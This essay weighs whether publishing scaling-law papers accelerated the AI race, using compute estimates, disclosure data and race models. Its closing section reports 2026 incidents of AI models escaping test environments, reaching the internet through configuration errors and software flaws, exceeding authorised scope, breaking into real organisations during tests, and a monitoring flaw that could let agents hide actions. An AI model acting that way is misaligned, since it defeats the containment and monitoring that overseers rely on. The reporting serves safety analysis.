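*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose about their models and business. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the least disclosed topics. Some of the fall may come from new questions and newly added companies, but some comes from companies withholding information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10²³ operations for its main model in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. In the 2024 edition, several companies revealed their training compute for the first time after the index's organisers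 asked them for a report. That suggests that companies don't always withhold the number for strategic reasons, at least among developers behind the frontier.

Outsiders' estimates of the compute used to train the leading models are poor. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that the company had trained Claude Mythos Preview with around 10²⁷ operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports one claim, which it calls dubious, that a training run at xAI used 10²⁷ operations, and other estimates nearer 10²⁶.

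Companies sometimes correct guesses about their models. Willison (2025) records that Anthropic contacted the writer Ethan Mollick after he published a piece, to tell him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The public learned this because Mollick had apparently got it wrong. At the rental price in the earlier example of a training run, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

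Professional estimators have the same trouble. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* gives a 90% range when a firm discloses too little for a precise figure. For a model by the Chinese company MiniMax, the range for spending on compute is $5 million to $51 million. The top of that range is about ten times the bottom, the same ratio as between the American and European thresholds.

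Counting a company's chips reveals little about the size of any one training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* concludes with some confidence that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in total compute in 2025. But Epoch AI also estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The totals are also uncertain, and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that its figures for leading developers are more tentative than Epoch AI's usual data.

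This secrecy harms forecasts and public debate, including the dispute over McCandlish's claim, more than it harms regulators, who can demand the number.

Sharing in confidence already happens on a small scale. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a passage in which Anthropic said that its most direct evidence about one research advance was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail, which lets them check the claim, but everyone else has to trust the reviewers.

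### Training advanced AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo makes the broadest case for publicity in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. In 2025 he guessed that companies typically announce a new AI capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects this gap to widen as companies approach artificial general intelligence, because their leaders will fear that announcements would provoke a public backlash and make competitors race harder. A few dozen people would then decide whether the most powerful systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. If these people wrongly trusted a misaligned system, it might stop them from discovering their mistake. Even if they judged correctly, they would hold unprecedented power.

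Kokotajlo argues against private briefing. In his scenario the White House knows about the project, which makes the secret easier to keep because a president who is already involved will treat a whistleblower as a traitor. He used to think that openness would fuel a dangerous race, but now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway and that China will find out through spying. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

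He proposes that companies report their best internal results on capability tests, publish their case that their systems are safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. He does not want them to publish everything. He accepts that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, but expects 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into examining the safety arguments.

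One reply is that the Soviet comparison fits China better than it fits other American companies, which probably can't spy on each other so well. Access to an unreleased model would let rivals train on its outputs. News of its abilities would show them which research directions work and help them raise money. Transparency might also help companies that spend less on safety, if those that spend the most also guard their secrets best.

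The reply is stronger against some of Kokotajlo's measures than others. A published safety argument does little to help a competitor build a stronger model, while wide access to the model helps a good deal, even with monitoring. Test results fall in between, because a competitor can learn from them that an ability is possible but not how to achieve it.

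## How the same publications could speed up the race

Race acceleration is how much faster competing developers progress with a publication than they would have without it. Suppose a rival reads DeepMind's recipe and trains a model in December 2022 that it would otherwise have trained in April 2023. The paper accelerated that rival by four months, whatever the model cost.

A publication can also speed up followers without moving the leaders. If a company two years behind closes half the gap, the world's most capable model still arrives on the same day, but the leader has one year to spare instead of two. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues define race dynamics as the pressure to reach milestones first and to keep up with competitors. They describe how, when 20 laboratories are all within three months of the leader, careful laboratories feel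 pressure to cut back on safety and the least careful one has a better chance of winning.

### Persuasion, efficiency and entry

Published scaling laws could speed up competitors in three ways, and different pieces of knowledge drive each.

| Route | What changes | Knowledge that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Sceptical executives and investors agree to pay for a larger model | Loss falls predictably, and the exponents say by how much |
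| Efficiency | Developers reach the same loss with less compute | The recipe for splitting compute |
| Entry | Groups that couldn't afford to compete now can | The recipe, and each model's compute, which tells a newcomer the price |

Forecasts and legal thresholds depend on the public knowing that AI models improve predictably with scale, but the same fact persuades developers to build larger models. Getting those benefits therefore means accepting some risk of a faster race, though none of the benefits required publishing the training recipe.

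### Who paid because of scaling laws

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several of the company's future founders developed scaling laws in 2019, and the results partly justified training GPT-3. OpenAI, which trained the model, was acting on its own results and could have done so without publishing them.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. According to TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025), a summary of an interview with Microsoft's chief executive, OpenAI's Sam Altman approached Nadella that year and cited the scaling laws paper as evidence that large language models could work. The paper didn't come out until January 2020, so either Altman was describing unpublished results or a date in this account is wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*, covers the same interview and gives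 other motives for the investment. Microsoft wanted a foothold in AI and a way to promote its cloud service. Gates, the company's co-founder, expected it to lose the money.

Microsoft was also afraid of falling behind. Fortune (2024) describes a 2019 email in which Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Nadella and Gates that he was struck by the scale of ambition at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain.

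OnMSFT, a Microsoft news site, quotes Nadella telling WIRED that he became "a believer" in this generation of AI when the GPT-3 model turned out to be very good at programming, although its training had covered much more than code.

Executives and investors now routinely talk about scaling laws. *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*, published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes the largest platform companies as investing in scaling as the main driver of AI innovation. When asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast about the big cloud companies spending $500 billion a year, Nadella said that scaling laws seemed to be working. But by then the companies had successful products to point to, and an executive can mention scaling laws even if the papers didn't change any budget.

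*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of Rethink Priorities case studies on how models like GPT-3 spread, gives better evidence that rivals lacked conviction. DeepMind and Google seem to have been held back because they hadn't grasped how useful such models were, or how predictable the gains from scaling would be. OpenAI had published evidence of that predictability four months before GPT-3 came out. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3.

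This timing doesn't show how much of the effect came from the paper and how much from GPT-3. But Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the strongest accelerating factor, ahead of donated computing power and free training software. If that is right, most of the persuading would have happened without the paper, as long as OpenAI still released GPT-3.

### What the recipe was worth

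The corrected version of DeepMind's formula gives a value for the 2022 recipe. Gopher's excess loss, the part above the floor, was 0.182, and Chinchilla's was 0.156 with 5.9 × 10²³ operations. For a developer that splits its compute well, excess loss falls as compute to the power 0.178. Matching Gopher therefore takes

$$5.9 \times 10^{23} \times \left(\frac{0.156}{0.182}\right)^{1/0.178} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{23}$$

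operations, half of what DeepMind spent on Gopher. At fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute, a factor of two is worth about five months.

The saving grows with scale. If a developer had followed OpenAI's 2020 recipe from GPT-3 up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, it would have trained a model with 3.6 trillion parameters on only 920 billion tokens. The formula gives that model an excess loss of 0.108. The 2022 recipe reaches the same loss with about a quarter of the compute, a saving equivalent to nearly 11 months.

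The larger figure assumes that no rival would have found the error on its own. That is unlikely, since Google and DeepSeek later reached nearly the same split in their own tests. But checking a published answer is easier than realizing there is a mistake to look for.

The recipe made it easier for newcomers to enter the race. Wasil and colleagues think the Chinchilla paper may have increased the number of groups able to develop powerful language models. Rethink Priorities found that access to compute was the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, followed by expertise, so a recipe that halves the compute needed reduces newcomers' main obstacle.

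The saving doesn't last for a newcomer chasing the leaders. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs has risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which cancels a twofold saving in under ten months. A group that only wants to match an existing model keeps the saving. But the first openly released model as good as GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came out 23 months after GPT-3 and only two months after the Chinchilla paper, so the paper's recipe can hardly have helped.

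### Compute growth before and after 2020

If the papers had persuaded many people to spend much more, the compute used for the largest models should have grown faster after 2020 than before. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected compute figures for 123 milestone systems. From 2010, compute for ordinary systems doubled about every six months. Compute for a separate group of very large models, beginning with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo in late 2015, started at a much higher level and doubled about every ten months.

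Epoch AI later repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates, and its *Trends in AI* updates the figures to November 2026. The table converts doubling times to yearly growth.

| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | Very large models | Late 2015 to early 2022 | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at the time of release | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9× |
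| Epoch AI | Ten largest at the time of release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | 2020 to November 2026 | 5× |

The fivefold growth since 2020 is a sharp acceleration from a baseline of 2.3-fold growth, but a slowdown from one of 6.9-fold growth. Neither baseline is very good. The 2.3× figure comes from 16 models, and Sevilla and colleagues warn that noise may explain why it is so low. The 6.9× figure includes years when developers were starting from tiny runs and could grow quickly on existing hardware. Epoch AI suggests that runs above about 10²² operations needed large dedicated clusters, which slowed growth. It dates a slowdown for language models to around mid-2020, close to GPT-3's launch, when these models caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds.

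The data are also too coarse to show a small effect. Epoch AI extrapolated training compute from GPT-3 to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Fourfold yearly growth predicts that the largest model would take about 10²⁵ operations to train, and fivefold growth predicts 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ lies between them. The gap between the two predictions equals about eight months of fivefold growth, so the papers could have brought GPT-4 forward by several months without a visible effect in these data.

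An unchanged growth rate wouldn't prove that the papers had no effect, because growth might otherwise have slowed. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as the record holder of 2017. They also cite researchers who thought the earlier pace was unsustainable. Most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. At 2.4-fold growth a year, the cost of a frontier training run rises about 190-fold in six years. Sustaining the growth therefore requires people to pay far more each year, and a published scaling law may have helped to keep them willing to do so.

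Compute totals also don't measure the recipe's main effect, a better model for the same compute, or the number of competitors. The steady rate does make it unlikely that the papers caused a large and lasting jump in the size of the biggest runs, unless they happened to offset a slowdown of about the same size.

ChatGPT's effect is easier to see. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI attributes the 2023 surge partly to Nvidia's new H100 chip.

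### Whether publicity was reckless

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that existing methods, given enough compute and data, will keep producing more capable systems, perhaps beyond human intelligence. *Just Pivot to AI*, an online post written after ChatGPT's release, argues that as long as few people believed this, doing anything that might convince more of them was extremely risky and very unethical. Its author had urged people not to work on AI at all, and stopped only because the hypothesis was no longer a secret.

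Wasil and colleagues give a more general reason for caution, which is that a laboratory can't take back a finding once it has been published. When the consequences are very uncertain, this favours waiting, since the laboratory can still publish later.

Anthropic accepted part of this argument. It wrote in March 2023 that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems better at any sort of task, because it doesn't want to advance the rate of progress. One of its examples was research that makes large language models more efficient, which describes the Chinchilla recipe well. Anthropic also said it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

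The policy is good evidence that people who had helped discover scaling laws took the risk of speeding up the race seriously. It is weaker evidence of how much publishing speeds up the race, because withholding efficient training methods also protects a company's commercial position. A company that publishes nothing can still spur its rivals by selling a good product.

The case against the papers is weakest where it claims that they persuaded companies to join the race, as *Just Pivot to AI* itself shows. According to the post, the hypothesis remained a secret even though the proof was public, people knew informal versions well before 2019, and it took ChatGPT to convince Meta's AI researchers. By then, OpenAI's paper had been public for nearly three years, and Meta had already built OPT-175B. If that didn't convince one of the richest potential competitors, the formula was not very persuasive.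 A team at Baidu had published the basic pattern in 2017, and large companies were already training larger and larger models.

Discovering scaling laws may have accelerated the race considerably even if publishing them did not. The laws partly justified GPT-3, which did a great deal to spur DeepMind and Google into action.

The argument that publication sped up the race applies more strongly to DeepMind's 2022 paper. Rivals could learn that scale works by using GPT-3, but they can't tell from using a chatbot how its developer divided compute between model size and training text. The paper gave every developer that answer, which was worth about five months at Gopher's scale.

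### A working range

It is reasonable to assume that the two papers together cause leading developers to reach any given level of ability one to twelve months earlier, with a central guess of about four months.

A one-month speedup would be right if GPT-3 and ChatGPT were nearly the whole reason companies started spending, and the leading companies were about to find the recipe anyway. Twelve months would require the recipe to have saved leading developers the full five months, and the 2020 paper to have led them to start spending about half a year earlier. The central guess attributes most of the speedup to the recipe and allows for some rediscovery.

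A much larger figure is hard to defend. If the largest training runs had grown only 2.3-fold a year after GPT-3, the slowest rate in the table, a run of GPT-4's size would have come in mid-2025, a little over two years later than it did. That delay would reflect everything that drove spending in the period, including GPT-3 itself, and not just the publications.

Individual followers may have gained more than twelve months, especially those that lacked the chips to test the recipe themselves. The range also includes only time gained so far, and does not show whether faster growth now means slower growth later.

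## Whether the benefits outweigh the acceleration

Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that publishing information about what language models can do makes the world safer, even if it brings more investment into AI. At the time, he ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team was deciding how much of this information to reveal. He was writing about test results and descriptions of how models behave, so his conclusion doesn't automatically apply to scaling laws. It rests on several separate premises, each of which may or may not hold for a scaling law.

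### Christiano's argument

The argument starts from the danger of underestimating AI systems. A company that thinks its model is harmless will spend too little on protecting it from theft. A company that means to be careful can still fail if, for example, it wrongly believes its model can't tell a test from real use. Christiano expects governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities, unless a disaster makes them act sooner. He thinks a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, though he admits the effect is hard to quantify.

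He also argues that outsiders learn more from published tests than developers do. People who work with language models every day already have a sense of what the models can do, while officials and academics in other fields don't. Another enthusiastic investor makes little difference to the developers pushing hardest for speed, because shortages of chips and trained researchers already hold them back.

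Faster AI progress now is partly offset by slower progress later. Christiano's example is language model agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task step by step. If companies spend billions on larger models and only millions on agents, many cheap improvements to agents are left unmade, and progress jumps when someone pays for them. Making some of those improvements early leaves fewer for later. He guesses that speeding up AI by one day through better agents slows it by half a day later, and he is sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

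That half day may be worth as much as the whole day lost, because people can do more with their time once AI systems are powerful. Researchers can study real failures in the laboratory, and politicians pay attention. Christiano guessed that a day of technical work at that stage would be about twice as useful as one in 2023. For policy work, he thought one extra day in 2023 was far better than two a few years earlier, and expected the value of a day to double several more times.

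His "wild guess" is that sharing information about capabilities does 5 to 10 times as much good as the acceleration does harm. He warns that the post isn't a complete or convincing argument for his view.

Other people who work on AI risk mostly agreed that measuring capabilities was worth some acceleration. For *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023), Cotra asked 47 experienced people whether Open Philanthropy should invite proposals to measure what language models can do. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits were larger, and she wanted to check that most of her colleagues didn't disagree. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Cotra chose the sample herself and disclosed that she is married to Christiano. Jared Kaplan, the first author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper, replied,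 but his answer is private.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, leaned positive but distinguished between kinds of work. He would have opposed a $5 million run that trained a leading model on many game environments, but thought fine-tuning runs under about $1 million were probably good. This distinction matters for scaling laws because they help people train better models as well as measure them.

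### Which premises hold for scaling laws

Christiano's premise about the value of later time applies to acceleration from any cause. The other premises depend on what people learn from a publication.

Officials can test a model to learn what it can do now, but they can learn little about a larger model's abilities from a scaling law for loss. The papers of 2020 and 2022 therefore gave the public more information about the pace of progress than about any particular danger.

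The premise about outsiders holds only for some facts. The finding that loss falls predictably informed forecasters and legislators who had no models of their own. But investors are outsiders too, and they may respond to the same finding by spending more. The premise fails completely for DeepMind's recipe, which is useful to almost nobody except developers. A commenter on Christiano's post drew a similar line, classing training techniques for base models as bad to share and evaluation results as fine.

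Scaling laws and agents differ most in repayment. Christiano points out that the average repayment across all kinds of progress must be zero, because speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI one day closer. Neglected areas have above-average repayment and crowded ones below-average. He puts software above zero, and more or better chips well below it. He also says that this argument matters less for the efficiency of language models than for agents. DeepMind's recipe was a gain in efficiency, so its repayment probably lies between zero and the half day he guesses for agents. OpenAI's 2020 finding encouraged companies to spend more on chips, staff and data together, which is close to speeding up everything, so its repayment should be near zero.

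One of Christiano's thought experiments favours early publication. He thinks there would have been less risk if humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with a larger research community and a larger number of worse computers. Raising spending much further would then have been prohibitively difficult, so progress would have slowed and become easier to regulate. A paper that brought spending forward in 2020 could have helped in the same way, but only if companies had then run out of room to spend more. The steady growth in training compute shows that they have not yet done so. However, Christiano thought that acceleration from 2023 onwards was harmful on balance, partly because companies were already on course to scale up by another five orders of magnitude.

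One of Christiano's reasons for liking AI agents counts against scaling laws. Agents work through steps that people can read, and better agents let a developer reach a given ability with a smaller model. He thinks this is safer than reaching it with a larger model, and scaling laws show developers how to build the larger model.

### What a day of speed-up costs

Suppose that a publication speeds up progress by one day. Society then spends one day less at today's level of AI, and *r* days more at some later level. If a later day is worth *v* times as much as a day now, the net cost, in days of today's value, is

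$$\text{cost per day of speed-up} = 1 - r \times v$$

Christiano's guesses for agents, *r* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, give a net loss of zero, which is why he was ambivalent about speeding up agents. For a scaling law, *r* = 0.2 is more plausible, which gives a net loss of 0.6 of a day. The table shows other combinations. A negative net loss means the speed-up does more good than harm.

| Share repaid later (*r*) | Later day worth the same (*v* = 1) | Worth twice as much (*v* = 2) | Worth four times as much (*v* = 4) |
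|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

A speed-up does no net harm when *r* equals 1/*v*, so the more valuable later time is, the less of it has to be regained to break even. If no time is regained, the value of later time makes no difference. The bottom row describes early spending that pays for new chip factories, which keep speeding up progress for years. In that case, publication uses up later days as well as present ones, so the speed-up does more harm when later time is more valuable.

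### Adding the benefits

The benefits have to be in the same unit for a comparison. Let *G* be everything society gained from using scaling laws, in months of today's value, so that a *G* of 6 leaves society as well prepared as six extra months would. Let *c* be the share of that gain that would not have existed without the publication, and *S* the speed-up in months. Publication does more good than harm if

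$$c \times G > S \times (1 - r v)$$

The central guess is that the two papers together caused a four-month speed-up, with a range of one to twelve months. The table gives the smallest *G* that makes publication worthwhile under three sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions | Cost per day | Break-even *G*, 1-month speed-up | Break-even *G*, 4-month speed-up | Break-even *G*, 12-month speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
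| Christiano's guesses for agents (*r* = 0.5, *v* = 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low repayment (*r* = 0.2, *v* = 2), half the gain needed publication | 0.6 | 1.2 months | 4.8 months | 14.4 months |
| Low repayment, nine-tenths of the gain would have come anyway | 0.6 | 6 months | 24 months | 72 months |

If all of the gain would have come without publication, no *G* is large enough to outweigh the acceleration. This could be the case if private briefings to governments would have brought the same benefits. Rediscovery by another group is different because it would also shrink *S*.

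Nobody has measured *G*. Under the middle assumptions, a four-month speed-up loses 2.4 months, and Christiano's ratio of 5 to 10 would make the gain 12 to 24 months. Publication would then be worthwhile if at least 10% to 20% of that gain depended on it. But his ratio was a guess about test results, which are more informative about particular dangers than scaling laws are, so the gain from scaling laws is probably smaller.

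The balance of benefits and acceleration differs between the two papers. Suppose that DeepMind's recipe accounts for three of the four months of acceleration and OpenAI's finding for one. At a loss of 0.6 of a day per day of acceleration, publishing the recipe lost 1.8 months, and none of the four claimed benefits needed it. On these numbers, publishing it was a net loss unless its repayment reached 0.5. Publishing OpenAI's finding lost one month if there was no repayment. If half of the finding's gain needed publication, publishing it was worthwhile once the gain passed two months, which is a modest requirement for a finding used in both public forecasts and compute thresholds. Half may be too high, however, because Baidu's team had published a similar pattern in 2017.

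### When openness makes a race more dangerous

The calculation above counts time, but publication can also change how careful developers are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a model of this effect. Two states compete to develop a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a capability *x*, drawn at random from the same range, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The chance that state 1 wins is

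$$P(\text{state 1 wins}) = \frac{e^{m k_1}}{e^{m k_1} + e^{m k_2}}$$

The winner uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both states with a payoff of 0. If the technology works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures enmity.

The parameter *m* is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead matters. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50.

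Emery-Xu and colleagues then compared races in which states know both capabilities with races in which each knows only its own. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader can be careful and still expect to win, but states that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. In a simulation with high enmity (η = 0.9), public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when *m* was below about 6, and more dangerous above it. In their summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, they write that there is "no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive".

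A close race is most dangerous when the state with the better performance always wins. The leader's safety level is then its capability lead divided by η, capped at 1. If η is 0.9, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of one-third and a 67% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 gives an 89% chance.

Cold War examples show that public information about a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up. In the 1950s the United States privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so it quickly built its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate public information might have prevented part of the build-up. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the Americans learned that they were a close second, and the space race began.

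Rivals can learn their relative positions from test results of the kind Christiano wanted to publish, so this model supports publishing them while progress is uncertain. Scaling laws may also raise *m* itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states expect a decisive race when they are certain about the key technical parameters. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries kept publishing their results. By 1942, American officials could forecast how long the work would take. The United States then sharply increased spending, and later went ahead with its first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models whether countries would agree to stop building superintelligence, also treats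 the race as deterministic when the required capability is certain.

A formula for turning money into lower loss could have a similar effect on AI companies. Sharing it may also narrow the gap between rivals, which is dangerous in a decisive race. But the AI race doesn't look highly decisive so far, because systems trained with less compute have sometimes outperformed those trained with more. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, and they caution against relying on any single model, including theirs.

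Their states choose a safety level only once, but the two companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the companies' top speed, and a disaster can happen only while the leading company is ahead of safety research. A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Both companies can keep to the pace of safety research if each will start racing as soon as the other does. This threat works only if racing is dangerous enough that both prefer keeping to that pace, which requires a yearly disaster rate of at least (1 − *g*)(α − β).

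Secrecy weakens the threat because a company that can hide its progress for a time *L* builds up a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival responds. With illustrative values of *g* = 0.5, α = 1, β = 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.5, all per year, and a constant disaster rate ahead of safety of 0.3 a year, the companies can sustain pacing as long as each can hide its progress for no more than 14 months. At a disaster rate of 0.25, the limit is about seven months. Kokotajlo guesses that companies announce a new ability three to nine months after they have it, a range that includes the seven-month limit. Below a rate of 0.2, pacing fails even without secrecy, and at 0.5 or above, the companies can sustain it however long they can hide their progress.

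The two models disagree about openness between close rivals because they give the rivals different ways to respond. In the older model, a state that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting its own safety. In the newer one, a company can see its rival speed up and respond, so openness discourages cheating. The newer model is more realistic because AI companies can change their plans from month to month. However, it has only two companies, and a third that kept racing could undo their restraint. Fudenberg and Koh recommend that companies reveal unreleased abilities, for example to outside evaluators working inside the company. Publishing a training recipe would not help with this, but publishing compute figures might.

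### Warnings without a plan

Christiano's estimate assumes that people who learn of a danger will do something useful about it. Nate Soares of MIRI doubted this in his reply to Cotra's survey, saying he had no idea whether funding capability tests would be good or bad. He wrote that tests might miss the real problems and create a false sense of security, and that even good tests might not help because nobody had a "workable plan for reacting" to the discovery of dangerous abilities. He expected developers either to carry on, perhaps by training models until the warning signs disappeared, or to realise how much trouble they were in and slow down drastically. He preferred to put the effort into hard limits on AI capabilities straight away.

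Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, had already used the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence, since it was a severe warning about biological risks and the world's response still fell short of what preventing a worse catastrophe would take. Soares considers one counterargument viable, which is that governments can be bad at one thing and good at another, even a harder one, so a single failure isn't overwhelming evidence. That might leave a 10% hope of a sensible response to AI.

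The objection applies even more strongly to scaling laws than to tests. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists features that help an event change people's minds, including being early enough, making a strong impression, and being sudden and unexpected. A scaling curve can come early, but it rises gradually, and the more accurately it predicts later results, the less those results surprise people.

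Forecasts may still prepare people to understand an event when it comes. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes someone who heard a computer talk and was immediately convinced that AI would surpass humans within a lifetime. That person had already spent years working out what such an ability would imply, and the post argues that most of the work happened before the event. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that almost no one is doing the same for policy by working out what to do after a warning, even though warnings now look more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed.

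### What prompted the reactions of 2026

Several warnings came in 2026, and companies and governments did react.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company paused the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release for two weeks.

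OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some agents escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

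OpenAI also dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external evaluations of its models' cyber abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

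| Reaction | What prompted it | Role of scaling predictions |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York pass frontier AI bills, 2025 | Concern about future models | Compute threshold decides which models count |
| OpenAI's August pause | Escape of an unreleased model | None reported |
| Anthropic's halted evaluations, August | Probably the break-ins during testing | None reported |
| OpenAI's September pause | A research model reached the internet | None reported |
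| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal tests | None reported |
| California's review of its AI rules, September | Largely the Hugging Face attack | None reported |
| Anthropic postpones its next model, November | Abilities of current models | Indirect, since the next model would be more capable |

Tests and incidents prompted nearly all the reactions in 2026. The 2025 bills came before the incidents, but there is no evidence that a forecast based on a scaling law led legislators to act.

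OpenAI's behaviour weakens Soares's objection more than he might have expected, because the company did stop, look for weaknesses and repair them before it resumed. That is a plan for reacting to a failure of containment, although a small one. The two pauses totalled 25 days, compared with an assumed speed-up of four months from the scaling papers. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it grows by only about 8% in 11 days.

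The repairs also dealt mainly with containment and monitoring, not with why models try to escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

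The industry's requests suggest that the larger plan is still missing. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported Amodei's September call to slow development so that safety research could catch up. More than 1,300 people signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.
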